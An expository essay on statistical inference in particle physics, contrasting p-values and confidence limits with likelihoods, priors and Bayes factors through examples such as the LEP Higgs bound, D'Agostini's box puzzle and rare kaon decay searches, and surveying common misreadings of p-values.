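# Why confidence levels and p-values can mislead, and the case for reporting Bayes factors or sensitivity bounds

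## What p-values, confidence limits and likelihoods are

Physicists usually report the outcome of a search for something new, such as an unseen particle or a rare decay, with p-values and confidence levels. Both are probabilities of data, calculated by assuming that some hypothesis is true. Readers often mistake them for a measure of how confident one may be in the hypothesis. Critics, including the physicist Giulio D'Agostini, hold that no calculation from the data alone can supply such confidence, because it also depends on what a person believed beforehand. They want experiments to publish only what the data contribute and leave the beliefs to the reader. Defenders of the usual methods value them because they have a known limit on how often they lead to error. Much of the dispute depends on the exact meaning of a few technical terms.

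In April 1998 the four experiments at LEP, an electron–positron collider at CERN, combined their searches for the Higgs boson, a particle that theory predicted but nobody had yet seen. They found no sign of it and reported a lower bound of 77.5 GeV on its mass, at the 95% confidence level. (A proton has a mass of a little under 1 GeV.) D'Agostini used this statement as a test case in *Confidence Limits*, and D'Agostini's *Bayesian Reasoning Versus Conventional Statistics in High Energy Physics* (1998) records several different readings of it among physicists, some of them members of the LEP teams. The 95% cannot be a share of Higgs masses, since there is only one, and it either exceeds 77.5 GeV or does not.

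### Two meanings of probability

One answer is that a probability is a frequency. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, defined it as the share of cases with some property in an imagined, infinite population. Saying that a die has a one-sixth probability of landing on five means that exactly one-sixth of the throws would be fives in an endless series with a die that never wears out. It doesn't forecast the results of any finite number of throws. Probability in this sense, called frequentist probability, applies only to outcomes that can recur. Cowan and Lista (2025), in *Statistics*, a chapter of particle physicists' standard reference handbook, point out that hypotheses and the possible values of a parameter therefore have no frequentist probabilities. For example, the possible values of the Higgs mass have none because we can't rerun the universe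 and count how often each one occurs.

The other answer is that a probability is a degree of belief, or credence. It runs from 0 to 1 and obeys the rules of probability, so a person who gives 95% to a claim must give 5% to its denial. For D'Agostini, holding a claim with 95% credence means being ready to bet on it at 19 to 1, and being as sure of it as of drawing a white ball from a box of 95 white balls and 5 black ones. People can also hold credences about fixed quantities, such as constants of nature. Laplace, for example, offered odds of 10,000 to 1 that his figure for the mass of Saturn was off by less than one part in a hundred. But two people with different information may hold different credences and both be reasoning correctly.

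### The counting experiment and the likelihood

Stripped to its simplest form, a search is an exercise in counting. Physicists decide in advance what a candidate event looks like, run the detector, and count the candidates. Call the count n. Some candidates come from familiar processes that happen to resemble the signal; b, the background, is the number of these that the physicists expect on average, and for simplicity they know it exactly. A real signal would add s events on average, and s is what they want to learn. The count then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard law for independent rare events, with mean s + b:

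P(n | s, b) = (s + b)ⁿ e^(−(s + b)) / n!

The vertical bar means "given". In *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, Porter (2025) works through this case at length because physicists are still confused about how to report even such a simple measurement.

Suppose b = 1 and the detector records n = 5. With no signal (s = 0), the probability of exactly five events is 0.0031. It rises to 0.175 at s = 4 and falls to 0.022 at s = 10. When n is fixed at the observed count and s varies, as it does here, the formula is the likelihood of s. Fisher defined the likelihood of a parameter value as proportional to the probability that the observed data would occur if that value were correct. In this example the likelihood peaks at s = n − b = 4.

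A likelihood is not a probability distribution for s, though it is easily mistaken for one. With s fixed, the formula sums to 1 over all possible counts, but with n fixed, the area under the likelihood curve over s need not be 1. For n = 0 and b = 1, it is e⁻¹, or 0.37. *p Values, Hypothesis Tests, and Likelihood* (Goodman 1993) quotes a later passage in which Fisher warned against this confusion. He wrote that "the probability of A or B" has a plain meaning, but "the likelihood of A or B" is like "the income of Peter or Paul", which nobody can state without knowing which of the two is meant. Because a likelihood is defined only up to a constant factor, only ratios of likelihoods matter. With b = 1, for example, five events are 57 times as probable if s = 4 as if s = 0.

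### Prior, posterior and Bayes' theorem

To turn that ratio into a credence one needs a starting point. The prior is the credence in a hypothesis before the data are taken into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects them. The probability that a hypothesis H is true and the data occur can be written in two ways, as P(H) × P(data | H) or as P(data) × P(H | data). Setting the two equal for each of two hypotheses, and dividing one equation by the other, removes P(data) and leaves the theorem in its odds form:

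P(H₁ | data) / P(H₂ | data) = [P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Suppose a physicist considers only s = 0 and s = 4, and before the run thought s = 4 a hundred times less credible than s = 0. Observing five events multiplies those odds of 1 to 100 by 57, which gives 0.57 to 1, a credence of about 36% in the signal. A colleague who began at even odds would reach 98% with the same data.

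Real hypotheses seldom specify an exact value of s. Under a hypothesis such as "there is a signal of some strength", the probability of the data is the likelihood averaged over the prior for s. The ratio of two such averages is called a Bayes factor. When s can take any value, its posterior is a curve proportional to the likelihood times the prior. An interval containing 95% of the area under that curve is a 95% credible interval, which means the credence that s lies within it is 95%.

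### P-values and sigmas

A frequentist has no prior to work with and so approaches the five events differently. The p-value is the probability, if the tested hypothesis is true, of data at least as discrepant with it as those observed. What counts as discrepant is a choice. For the background-only hypothesis, s = 0, the natural choice is an excess, because an excess is what a signal would produce. The p-value is then the probability of five events or more:

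p = 1 − e⁻¹ (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) = 0.0037

Most of this, 0.0031, is the probability of exactly five events, and the rest is the probability of six or more, which nobody observed. Under the hypothesis s = 10, the mean is 11. Five events are then fewer than expected, so the p-value is the probability of five or fewer, 0.038.

A p-value of 0.0037 means that if there is no signal and physicists repeat the experiment endlessly, 0.37% of the repetitions will produce a p-value of 0.0037 or smaller. Cowan and Lista add that the p-value is not the probability of the hypothesis, which frequentist statistics does not define.

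Particle physicists usually restate a p-value as a number of sigmas, Z. On a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Z is the point beyond which the upper tail has area p, so Z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where Φ(Z) is the area to the left of Z. A p-value of 0.0037 is about 2.7 sigma. The conversion does not use any standard deviation from the experiment. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) says that sigmas give a better feel for small probabilities, but warns that two conventions are in use. Three sigma corresponds to a p-value of 0.0013 if only the upper tail counts and 0.0027 if both tails do. The table uses the upper tail, the usual choice for a signal that can only add events.

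| Significance | p-value | About one in | Smallest count that reaches it when b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sigma | 0.16 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 sigma | 0.023 | 44 | 4 |
| 3 sigma | 0.0013 | 740 | 6 |
| 4 sigma | 0.000032 | 32,000 | 8 |
| 5 sigma | 0.00000029 | 3.5 million | 10 |

By convention, a 3 sigma result is called "evidence for" a new effect, and a 5 sigma result a "discovery". Five events over a background of one would meet neither threshold. In *Five sigma revisited*, Lyons (2023) states that a discovery requires the chance of so large an effect to be at most 3 in ten million, assuming that the effect is merely a statistical fluctuation.

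The 5 sigma threshold is a convention, not a mathematical requirement. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces it to the 1960s, when physicists searched for new particles by looking for bumps in graphs. One of them, Arthur Rosenfeld, estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, and *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) uses his estimate to explain the convention. If each potential bump had a 1 in 32,000 chance of being a false 4 sigma effect, luck alone would produce about three such effects a year. It would produce a false 5 sigma effect about once in 35 years.

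The custom for ruling things out is much laxer. Physicists commonly exclude a model once its p-value drops below 0.05. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) states that this rule will wrongly exclude a true model at most 5% of the time. The 95% in the Higgs statement comes from this rule.

### Neyman's construction

When a search finds nothing, researchers still need to state how large a signal it could have missed. In 1937 the mathematician Jerzy Neyman published a general method for making such statements, which he named confidence intervals. The method has two steps, and the first comes before anyone looks at the data.

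For each possible value of s, the analyst chooses an acceptance range, which is a set of counts whose total probability is at least 95% if that value is the true one. Many sets meet this condition. To obtain an upper limit on s, the analyst leaves out the lowest counts, because a large signal makes them improbable. In an experiment with no background (b = 0), a count of zero has probability e⁻², or 13.5%, if s = 2. This is more than the 5% that can be left out, so zero must stay in the range. If s = 4, a count of zero has probability 1.8% and can be left out, but counts of zero and one together have probability 9.2%, so a count of one must stay.

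| True s | Acceptance range | Probability of a count in the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and above | 100% |
| 2 | 0 and above | 100% |
| 3 | 1 and above | 95.0% |
| 4 | 1 and above | 98.2% |
| 5 | 2 and above | 96.0% |
| 7 | 3 and above | 97.0% |
| 10 | 5 and above | 97.1% |

In the second step one runs the experiment, notes the count, and collects every value of s whose acceptance range includes it. Those values form the confidence interval. Suppose the count is zero. The ranges for s = 1 and s = 2 include zero, and the range for s = 3 does not. The exact boundary lies where the probability of a zero count has fallen to 5%:

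e^(−s) = 0.05, so s = ln 20 = 2.996

With no expected background and no observed events, the 95% upper limit is therefore 3.0 signal events. Cowan and Lista tabulate limits of 4.74 for one observed event and 6.30 for two.

The same steps give two-sided intervals if one trims the acceptance ranges at both ends. For n = 5, leaving out at most 5% at each end gives a 90% interval for the mean s + b from 1.97 to 10.51. With b = 1, the interval for s is 0.97 to 9.51. Cowan and Lista point out that one can get the same interval by computing a p-value for every value of the parameter and keeping the values that are not rejected. The two values tested earlier fall outside the interval because their p-values, 0.0037 for s = 0 and 0.038 for s = 10, are below the 0.05 allowed at each end.

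A lower bound on a mass works the same way, with one more step. Theory predicts how many Higgs events LEP should have produced for each possible mass. At a given collision energy, heavier Higgs bosons are rarer, so excluding large signals excludes small masses. *Search for the Standard Model Higgs Boson at LEP* gives LEP's final bound as 114.4 GeV. That bound comes from a variant of the test. *Searching for Higgs* (2011) explains that, at each mass, the physicists divided the p-value of the signal-plus-background hypothesis by the corresponding probability for background alone, then quoted the lowest mass at which this ratio, CLs, equalled 0.05. Dividing by a number below 1 makes a mass harder to exclude, so the variant is conservative.

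### What coverage promises

Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which a method's interval contains the true value. Neyman's construction guarantees coverage of at least 95%, because for any true s the count falls in the acceptance range for that s at least 95% of the time, and the interval contains the true s exactly when the count falls in that range. The last column of the table above is therefore also the coverage of the upper limit. It often exceeds 95% because counts are whole numbers, so the acceptance range can seldom leave out exactly 5% of the probability. If the true s is 2, coverage is 100%, because the lowest upper limit the method can produce is 3.0.

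This guarantee holds for every possible true value, without a prior, if the assumed probability law is correct. It also doesn't require anyone to repeat the same experiment. Neyman imagined a statistician who applies the method at the 99% level to a thousand different problems, each with its own unknown parameter. About 99% of the resulting statements will be true.

The guarantee does not apply to a single interval once it has been calculated. Neyman himself asked whether, if the calculated limits are 1 and 2, the probability that the true value lies between them is 99%. His answer was "obviously in the negative". The true value is a constant, so the frequentist probability is 1 if it lies between the limits and 0 if it does not. He compared the statistician to the owner of a roulette bank, who knows how often the bank will win in the long run. Learning that the ball has stopped at a particular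 number does not help the owner guess how the gamblers have bet.

Coverage is also an average over all possible counts, and it need not hold among experiments with the same count. In background-free searches for a signal of true strength s = 4, about 1.8% record no events and give an upper limit of 3.0. Those limits are all wrong, but they would all be right if the true strength were 1.

In the frequentist reading, the 95% in the 1998 statement describes the procedure. Whatever the mass of the Higgs boson, a procedure with this coverage sets a bound above the true mass in at most 5% of cases. Physicists found the particle in 2012 with a mass of about 125 GeV, so this bound was correct. Porter goes further and treats an interval purely as a description of the measurement, another way of reporting that the detector recorded n events. Readers may then draw their own conclusions about s.

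### Where the methods came from

The tools that physicists now use side by side were developed separately, and partly in opposition to one another. The p-value is older than Fisher, but Goodman credits him with setting out the logic of its use and ways to calculate it in many situations. Fisher meant it to measure the evidence in a single experiment, to be weighed with whatever else was known, and he wanted any threshold to be flexible. He rejected priors, which he thought too uncertain for scientific work.

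In 1928 Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed a different kind of method, the hypothesis test. The experimenter names an alternative hypothesis and fixes in advance how often the test may go wrong. In the counting experiment with b = 1, keeping false alarms below 5% requires a threshold of four events, since background alone produces three or more in 8% of runs and four or more in 1.9%. If a signal with s = 4 exists, the count reaches four in 73% of runs and the test misses the signal in the rest. Counts of five and fifty give the same result, rejection of the background-only hypothesis. In 1933 Neyman and Pearson described their tests as "rules to govern our behaviour", which would keep a person from being wrong too often in the long run. They did not claim to measure evidence. Fisher scorned the tests as "acceptance procedures", suited to work other than science.

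The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys built a theory in which hypotheses and constants do have probabilities. Neyman conceded that in this theory one may assign a uniform prior to a parameter about which nothing is known and compute a posterior from it, but he objected that the result need not match any frequency. For a search with no background and no events, this calculation happens to give the same 95% upper limit as Neyman's construction. A uniform prior on s gives a posterior proportional to e^(−s), and 95% of its area lies below s = 3.0.

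## Why the data alone cannot fix how confident one should be

The two physicists saw the same five events and ended at 36% and 98% only because their priors differed. Critics of confidence levels use cases like this one to make a general argument with four premises.

1. To be confident in a hypothesis to some degree is to hold a credence in it.
2. Anyone who revises a credence in the light of data should follow Bayes' theorem.
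3. Bayes' theorem yields a posterior only if one supplies a prior.
4. Physicists calculate p-values and confidence limits without a prior.

The critics conclude that a p-value or a confidence limit cannot state how confident one should be in a hypothesis.

A limit can still happen to match someone's credence, as the limit of 3.0 does for a physicist with a uniform prior. But a physicist with a different prior who sees the same data calculates the same limit and should hold a different credence, so no single number calculated from the data can be right for both.

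### The box problem

D'Agostini illustrates the argument with a puzzle about a condemned prisoner. A box holds five balls, of which zero to five are white and the rest are black. The judges draw one ball at random, show the prisoner that it is black, and put it back. The prisoner will go free for correctly guessing the contents of the box, and may first ask the judges one question, as long as the answer doesn't give the contents away.

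An all-black box gives a black ball the highest probability, but whether it is the best guess depends on how the judges filled the box. They may have chosen at random among six boxes, one of each composition, which gives every composition a prior of 1/6. Or they may have picked five balls at random from a large bag, half white and half black, which gives the all-black box a prior of only 1/32. In either case, the prisoner multiplies each composition's prior by its probability of yielding a black ball, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

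| White balls in the box | Chance of drawing black | Six boxes: prior | Six boxes: after one black | Large bag: prior | Large bag: after one black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 5/15 | 1/32 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 4/5 | 1/6 | 4/15 | 5/32 | 4/16 |
| 2 | 3/5 | 1/6 | 3/15 | 10/32 | 6/16 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2/15 | 10/32 | 4/16 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/15 | 5/32 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/32 | 0 |

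If the judges chose among six boxes, the all-black box is the most probable, with a posterior of 1/3. If they filled the box from the bag, the box with two white balls is the most probable, at 3/8, and the all-black box has a posterior of only 1/16. So the prisoner should ask how the judges prepared the box.

In both cases, the draw multiplies the odds of "no white balls" against "two white balls" by the same factor, 5/3. Those odds rise from 1:1 to 5:3 in the first case, and from 1:10 to 1:6 in the second. A prisoner who gets no answer and thinks the two ways of filling the box are equally likely can average the two posteriors. Two white balls is then the most probable number, at 29%, and the all-black box gets 20%.

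Now let the judges repeat the draw, always returning the ball, and let every ball come out black.

| Black draws in a row | Credence in the all-black box, six boxes | Credence in the all-black box, large bag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 3% |
| 1 | 33% | 6% |
| 5 | 71% | 28% |
| 8 | 84% | 50% |
| 21 | 99% | 96% |

After five draws, a prisoner who believes the box was filled from the bag still thinks it most likely holds one white ball, with a probability of 47%. After eight draws, an all-black box is the most likely under either assumption, but this prisoner is only 50% sure of it, while the other is 84% sure. Both are more than 95% sure after 21 draws.

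### A run with no candidates

In the physics version of the puzzle, D'Agostini imagines that LEP runs very briefly at its highest energy. The detectors record no Higgs candidates, deuterons, zirconium, or organic molecules. They also record no events with four jets (sprays of particles), although such collisions routinely produce them. If physicists expect no background and detect each of these equally well, Neyman's construction gives the same 95% upper limit for all of them, 3.0 per run.

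Nobody would be equally confident in all these limits. Physicists were practically certain before the run that electron–positron collisions do not make organic molecules. They also knew the rate of four-jet events from earlier runs. Suppose that this rate implied four events in the short run. The chance of seeing none would then be 1.8%, and physicists who saw none would blame bad luck or a faulty detector and still believe that the rate was above the limit.

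Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, works out a similar case. A theorist's model predicts 3.0 events on average in a search without background, and the experiment sees none. That outcome has a probability of 5% if the model is true and 100% if it is false. Robert Cousins, a particle physicist in Los Angeles, asks students for the probability that the model is true, and the correct answer is that nobody can determine it from this information. If P is the prior, the posterior is

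0.05 P / (1 − 0.95 P)

| Prior credence in the model | Credence after no events |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99% | 83% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 0.05% |

The first row would suit a prediction of the Standard Model, the well-tested theory of known particles, and the last would suit a speculative idea such as large extra dimensions of space. Only the person who starts at 50% ends up with a credence near 5%.

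### Objections to the premises

Many frequentists reject the first premise, or deny that it matters for science. Gelman (2014), a Bayesian, accepts a colleague's definition of frequentist inference as designing procedures with guaranteed frequencies, an approach that "makes no pretense of representing anyone's beliefs". *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"* (2012), a post on Error Statistics, a blog that defends frequentist methods, argues that scientists want to capture the process that generated the data, and that it is a confusion to aim instead at describing our degrees of belief about it. The post proposes judging claims by severity, roughly how stringently the data have tested them.

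This objection shifts the dispute to whether experiments should publish confidence limits. It still supports the critics' conclusion, because a limit that represents nobody's beliefs does not state how confident anyone should be. Readers do treat these limits as credences. When D'Agostini polled physicists in July 1998, the large majority took the LEP bound to mean that the Higgs boson, if it exists, has a 95% chance of being heavier than 77.5 GeV.

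The usual defence of the second premise appeals to bets. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 95% to a claim and 10% to its denial. They should be willing to pay 95 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and 10 cents for one that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so buying both means spending $1.05 to receive $1. Leonard Savage and Bruno de Finetti developed arguments of this kind into a theory of how to revise beliefs and make decisions. Cousins finds these arguments compelling for personal beliefs, but doubts whether they are still compelling once scientists replace personal belief with something more official.

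Bayesian statistics has known gaps. Gelman and Yao (2020) begin their list in *Holes in Bayesian statistics* with the failure of the usual rules of conditional probability in quantum physics. That does not affect a search in which the unknown is a fixed rate. Searches do face another difficulty, which is that posterior probabilities must add up to 1 over all possible hypotheses, including those nobody has thought of. Astone and D'Agostini (1999), in *Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes*, give the example of a thermometer in a room that feels comfortable. People believe a reading of 21.7 °C, at 17.3 °C they suspect the calibration, and at 2.5 °C they are convinced that the thermometer is broken. Astone and D'Agostini use this to argue that a measurement modifies knowledge and never creates it from nothing. The example also shows how readily people bring in a hypothesis, the broken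 thermometer, that was not on anybody's list. Such hypotheses make credences harder to calculate, but the data alone still cannot fix what those credences should be.

The third premise follows from algebra, and it holds for frequencies too. *Comments on Methods for Setting Confidence Limits*, a talk Cousins gave at CERN in 2000, uses the example of a detector that identifies pions, a common type of particle. It flags 90% of pions and, by mistake, 1% of other particles. If pions make up a tenth of the beam, 91% of the flagged particles are pions. If they make up a thousandth, only 8% are. A frequentist therefore needs to know the composition of the beam, as well as the detector's error rates, just as a Bayesian does. Now suppose that an experiment shows a Higgs-like signature with probability 90% if the Higgs boson exists and 1% if it does not. To calculate how likely the Higgs boson is to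 exist given that signature, one needs the probability that it exists before seeing the result. That probability can't be found from the composition of a beam, and Cousins thinks that degree of belief is the most compelling way to define it.

A formal rule can be used to keep personal beliefs out of the prior. Jeffreys proposed one, still widely used, that derives the prior from the probability law of the measurement, so the prior depends on the apparatus. The rule gives a prior that is uniform in a particle's mass if the detector's errors follow a bell curve in the mass, but proportional to the mass if they follow a bell curve in its square. Nobody's opinion about the mass should depend on which detector somebody chose to build. The choice of rule also affects the answer. With no events and no background, the 95% upper limit is 3.0 for a uniform prior and 1.9 for Jeffreys's, and Kahrimanis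 points out that it is zero for a prior uniform in the logarithm of the rate. Cousins knows of no modern statistician who thinks that any prior can represent complete ignorance. José Bernardo, who helped to devise the best-known successor to Jeffreys's rule, wrote that "any prior reflects some form of knowledge".

Few people dispute the fourth premise, since Neyman wanted a method that would work without priors. Beliefs influence which searches physicists fund and how many sigmas they demand before announcing a discovery, but they do not enter the calculation of the p-value or the limit.

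### Are priors too subjective for science?

A more practical objection is that, even if the argument is right, a posterior that depends on personal belief seems to have no place in a scientific paper. In *Why Isn't Every Physicist a Bayesian?*, Cousins (1995) reviewed why particle physicists had mostly used frequentist methods and expected them to keep doing so, although many of them may reason as Bayesians without noticing. He also used simple examples to show that each approach can give unsatisfying results. In the CERN talk, he agreed, for the sake of discussion, that the best scientific way to reach the probability of a hypothesis is to start from a subjective prior, but he held that physicists would never accept such priors as the basis for reporting experimental results.

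An analysis involves judgement even without a prior. In a counting experiment, somebody decides what a candidate looks like and how to estimate the background. Gelman argues that priors are no more subjective than the bell curves and Poisson distributions in frequentist textbooks. But physicists can check a background estimate by counting events where they expect no signal, and they have no comparable check on a prior for the existence of a new particle.

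Bayesians also point out that an author can state a prior openly, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own. D'Agostini thinks it is worse to pretend to have none: "Only a perfect idiot has no prior". Cowan and Lista consider it important to show how the result changes under other reasonable priors, because the wider community may not share the analyst's beliefs. Michael Goldstein, a subjective Bayesian whom Cousins quotes, regards such a comparison as an analysis of the scientific community itself. The philosopher Henry Kyburg suggests in *Scope of Bayesian Reasoning* that people who cannot state an exact prior may still be willing to constrain it. In the example of the model that predicts 3.0 events, if everyone's prior lies between 10% and 50%, then after a search with no events everyone's posterior lies between 0.6% and 5%, so the community has learned something definite without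 agreeing on a prior.

The third reply is that enough data will outweigh the prior, as the black draws did in the box problem. In a precise measurement the likelihood is a narrow peak, and any reasonable prior is nearly constant across it, so physicists with quite different expectations reach almost the same posterior.

These replies are weakest in searches at the frontier, where the dispute over limits arose. If the priors in the last example range from 1% to 99%, the posteriors range from 0.05% to 83%. Publishing that range would be honest but not very informative. Running the experiment longer does not always help either. A search that can detect only signals of about one event or more cannot distinguish a true strength of 0.001 from one of 0.0001, so it does not change opinions about such small signals.

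Cousins uses three searches for rare decays of the long-lived kaon, a neutral particle, to show how widely real priors can differ. None of the experiments saw any candidates. Each team calculated the branching ratio (the share of kaons that decay in the way it was looking for) at which it would have seen one event on average, and published a 90% upper limit of 2.3 times that value. The corresponding factor for a 95% limit is 3.0.

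The first team looked for decays into two muons. Other measurements, together with well-established theory, implied a minimum branching ratio about six times the one-event value, well above the published limit. Cousins judged that one could still be 90% certain that the true value exceeded this minimum. Later experiments observed the decay at about the rate that theory required. The second search, for decays into a muon and an electron, explored new ground. Some speculative theories allowed a signal there, and Cousins had given it a few per cent chance of a discovery. The null result changed his opinion considerably. In the third search, for decays into a neutral pion and two neutrinos, the Standard Model predicted a branching ratio many orders of magnitude below the experiment's reach. Cousins knew of no plausible way it could be larger, so he was 90% certain that the true value was several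 orders of magnitude below the one-event value.

So the searches had the same count and used the same formula for the limit, but beliefs about the true value ranged from well above the limit to far below it. Cousins concludes that no typical prior exists for turning a search result into a typical posterior. D'Agostini's partial answer is that people who plan, finance and run an experiment usually think they have a reasonable chance of seeing something, and priors that express this optimism give results close to those of a uniform prior. He would let experimenters use a uniform prior to report a conventional limit to readers who share the optimism. But he makes an exception for the gravitational-wave detectors of the 1990s, whose operators expected to see nothing and ran them mainly to improve the instruments. The third kaon search seems to call for the same exception.

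The two sides are closer on how to report frontier searches than their general statements suggest. Cousins wants experiments to publish confidence intervals and likelihoods. He calls this a "halfway house", useful so long as nobody reads the numbers as probabilities of hypotheses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a committed Bayesian, argues in *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective* that papers should report likelihood ratios instead of posteriors, because an up-to-date posterior would have to include the evidence from every other paper. In the search with 3.0 predicted events, the ratio is 0.05. The believer and the sceptic can both multiply their own odds by it, and then by the ratio from the next experiment. The two sides still disagree about whether a confidence limit belongs beside that ratio in the published result.

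## Why a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true

In the 1990s physicists looked for gravitational waves by running detectors far apart and counting the moments when two of them registered a disturbance together. To estimate how many of these coincidences were accidental, they shifted one detector's record in time, which removes any real coincidences, and counted again. Astone and D'Agostini imagine a run in which 100 accidental coincidences are expected and the detectors record 130. If all coincidences are accidental, the probability of recording exactly 130 is 0.06%. This is not the probability that all 130 were accidental, so it does not imply that gravitational waves almost certainly caused some of them.

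Treating a p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true confuses the probability of the data given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the data, which can be very different. In *Probably a discovery*, D'Agostini (2011) compares the probability that a senator is a woman with the probability that a woman is a senator. In the United States, about a quarter of senators are women, while about one in seven million women is a senator.

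In the gravitational-wave example, getting from the p-value to the probability that the coincidences are all accidents requires an alternative hypothesis and a prior. The best-fitting alternative is a signal that adds 30 coincidences on average. Under that alternative, the probability of a count of 130 is 3.5%, which is 61 times the probability under accidents alone. A physicist who began at even odds between the two hypotheses would be 98% sure of a signal. But a physicist who shared the low expectations of the detectors' operators, and gave the signal one chance in 10,000 beforehand, should still be 99.4% sure that the coincidences are accidents.

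### Why p-values use tails

Another problem with the figure of 0.06% is that when many counts are possible, each one is improbable. Even a count of exactly 100, as close to expectation as possible, has a probability of only 4%. If physicists rejected a hypothesis whenever the observed count had a probability below 5%, they would reject this one whatever they saw.

A p-value avoids this problem by also including the probabilities of all larger counts. A count of 100 has a p-value of about one half, and a count of 130 has one of 0.23%, or 2.8 sigma. Astone and D'Agostini object that the p-value for 130 includes higher counts, which nobody observed. Neither 0.23% nor the earlier 0.06% is the probability of the background hypothesis, because both calculations assume that hypothesis is true.

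Astone and D'Agostini trace the appeal of such tests to their resemblance to proof by contradiction. A hypothesis that implies something false must be false, but one that only makes the observed result improbable may still be the best explanation available. For example, a free neutron has about 3 chances in 10,000 of lasting more than two hours. D'Agostini points out that a physicist who sees a neutron decay after that time has no reason to think anything was odd about it.

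### How many significant results are real

As with the pion detector, frequencies alone are enough to show the gap between a p-value and the probability that a hypothesis is true. Suppose physicists carry out 1,000 searches, 10 of which have a real signal to find. Each search has a power of 80%, meaning it detects a real signal 80% of the time. With a threshold of p < 0.05, the physicists find 8 of the 10 signals, but they also get about 50 false alarms from the other 990 searches (5% of 990 is 49.5). Only 8 of the roughly 58 positive results, or 14%, are real, although each has a p-value below 0.05.

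At a threshold of 3 sigma, the 990 searches produce only 1.3 false alarms on average, and 86% of the positive results are real. That percentage also depends heavily on how many searches have something to find.

| Searches with a real signal | Real share of results with p < 0.05 | Real share at 3 sigma or more | Real share at 5 sigma or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 99.8% | over 99.9999% |
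| 1 in 100 | 14% | 86% | 99.996% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 6% | 99.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.06% | 74% |

The figures in the table are for experiments with enough data to keep the power at 80% as the threshold rises. If physicists apply the 3 sigma threshold to experiments designed for p < 0.05, the power drops to about 30%, and the share of real effects in the second row falls from 86% to 69%.

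These shares describe all the results beyond a threshold, and a result that only just reaches it is weaker evidence than the average result in that group. Goodman compares a p-value to a school report that describes the student ranked 15th out of 100 as "within the top 15 percent", which is true but groups the student with 14 others who did better. In the example with 10 real signals, if the test statistic follows a bell curve, only about 3% of the results with a p-value very close to 0.05 are real. Statisticians have derived general bounds on how far a given p-value can shift the odds.

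### How scientists and the press read p-values

On 4 July 2012, ATLAS and CMS, the two large experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, announced a new particle at about 5 sigma. Both described the p-value correctly. The statistician David Spiegelhalter then checked how news outlets had explained it. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Explaining 5-sigma for the Higgs*, the BBC got it right, and the Wall Street Journal gave a good explanation followed by a bad one. The New York Times, the Daily Telegraph, the Independent, New Scientist, Live Science and Forbes all misreported the p-value as the probability that the result was a fluke or that the particle wasn't real. New Scientist wrote: "There's a 5-in-10 million chance that this is a fluke." This was an informal check of a few outlets, so it can't show how common the error is in the press.

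Specialists make the same mistake. *Higgs in a box* (2022), an explanation of the discovery, warns that the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, but a few sentences later it describes 5 sigma as a 1 in 3.5 million chance that a signal "is only caused by statistical fluctuations". *Update on Higgs data analysis* (2013), a post on the Error Statistics blog, notes that highly sophisticated analysts also use this supposedly forbidden language, and suggests looking for what is true in it. One charitable reading is that they mean the chance that fluctuations would produce such a signal, which is the correct definition.

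The error did little harm in 2012, because most physicists already expected the Higgs boson to exist and two experiments had found the same signal. It mattered more in April 2011, when CDF, an experiment at Fermilab in the United States, reported an unexpected 3.2 sigma bump in the masses of pairs of jets. Discovery News reported that the result had "a 99.7 percent chance of being correct". D'Agostini recalls that practically no expert in the field believed the result. CDF no longer saw the bump in 2014, after improving its jet calibration and analysing its full data.

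A p-value was also presented as the probability of a hypothesis in the argument over whether to close LEP in 2000. LEP's experiments had seen hints of a Higgs boson at 115 GeV, and supporters of a longer run circulated an email that gave the "probability as a background fluctuation" as 0.4%. D'Agostini asked whether they really felt 99.6% sure that the particle was there. He put that probability at a few per cent. CERN closed LEP, and the particle later proved too heavy for LEP to produce.

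Researchers have also measured this confusion with surveys. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond psychology*, recruited 1,479 students and researchers in China through online advertisements. Each participant read about an experiment with a p-value of either 0.008 or 0.21 and judged four statements about what the result meant. All four were false, including one that the experiment had revealed the probability that a hypothesis is true, but 89% of participants accepted at least one. Their average confidence in their answers was above 3.8 out of 5 for every statement. Times Higher Education reported that even among people working in mathematics and statistics, 85 to 90% made a mistake.

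The 89% figure does not show how many participants held any particular misconception. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would accept at least one 94% of the time, so the participants as a group did little better than guessing on this measure. The sample was also self-selected, and nearly two-thirds of those who started the survey dropped out.

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. The reviewers found that people in every group they examined, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, mistook p-values for probabilities of hypotheses. They did not calculate an overall rate because the studies differed too much. Some of the questionnaires were also faulty, and a few marked a wrong answer as correct.

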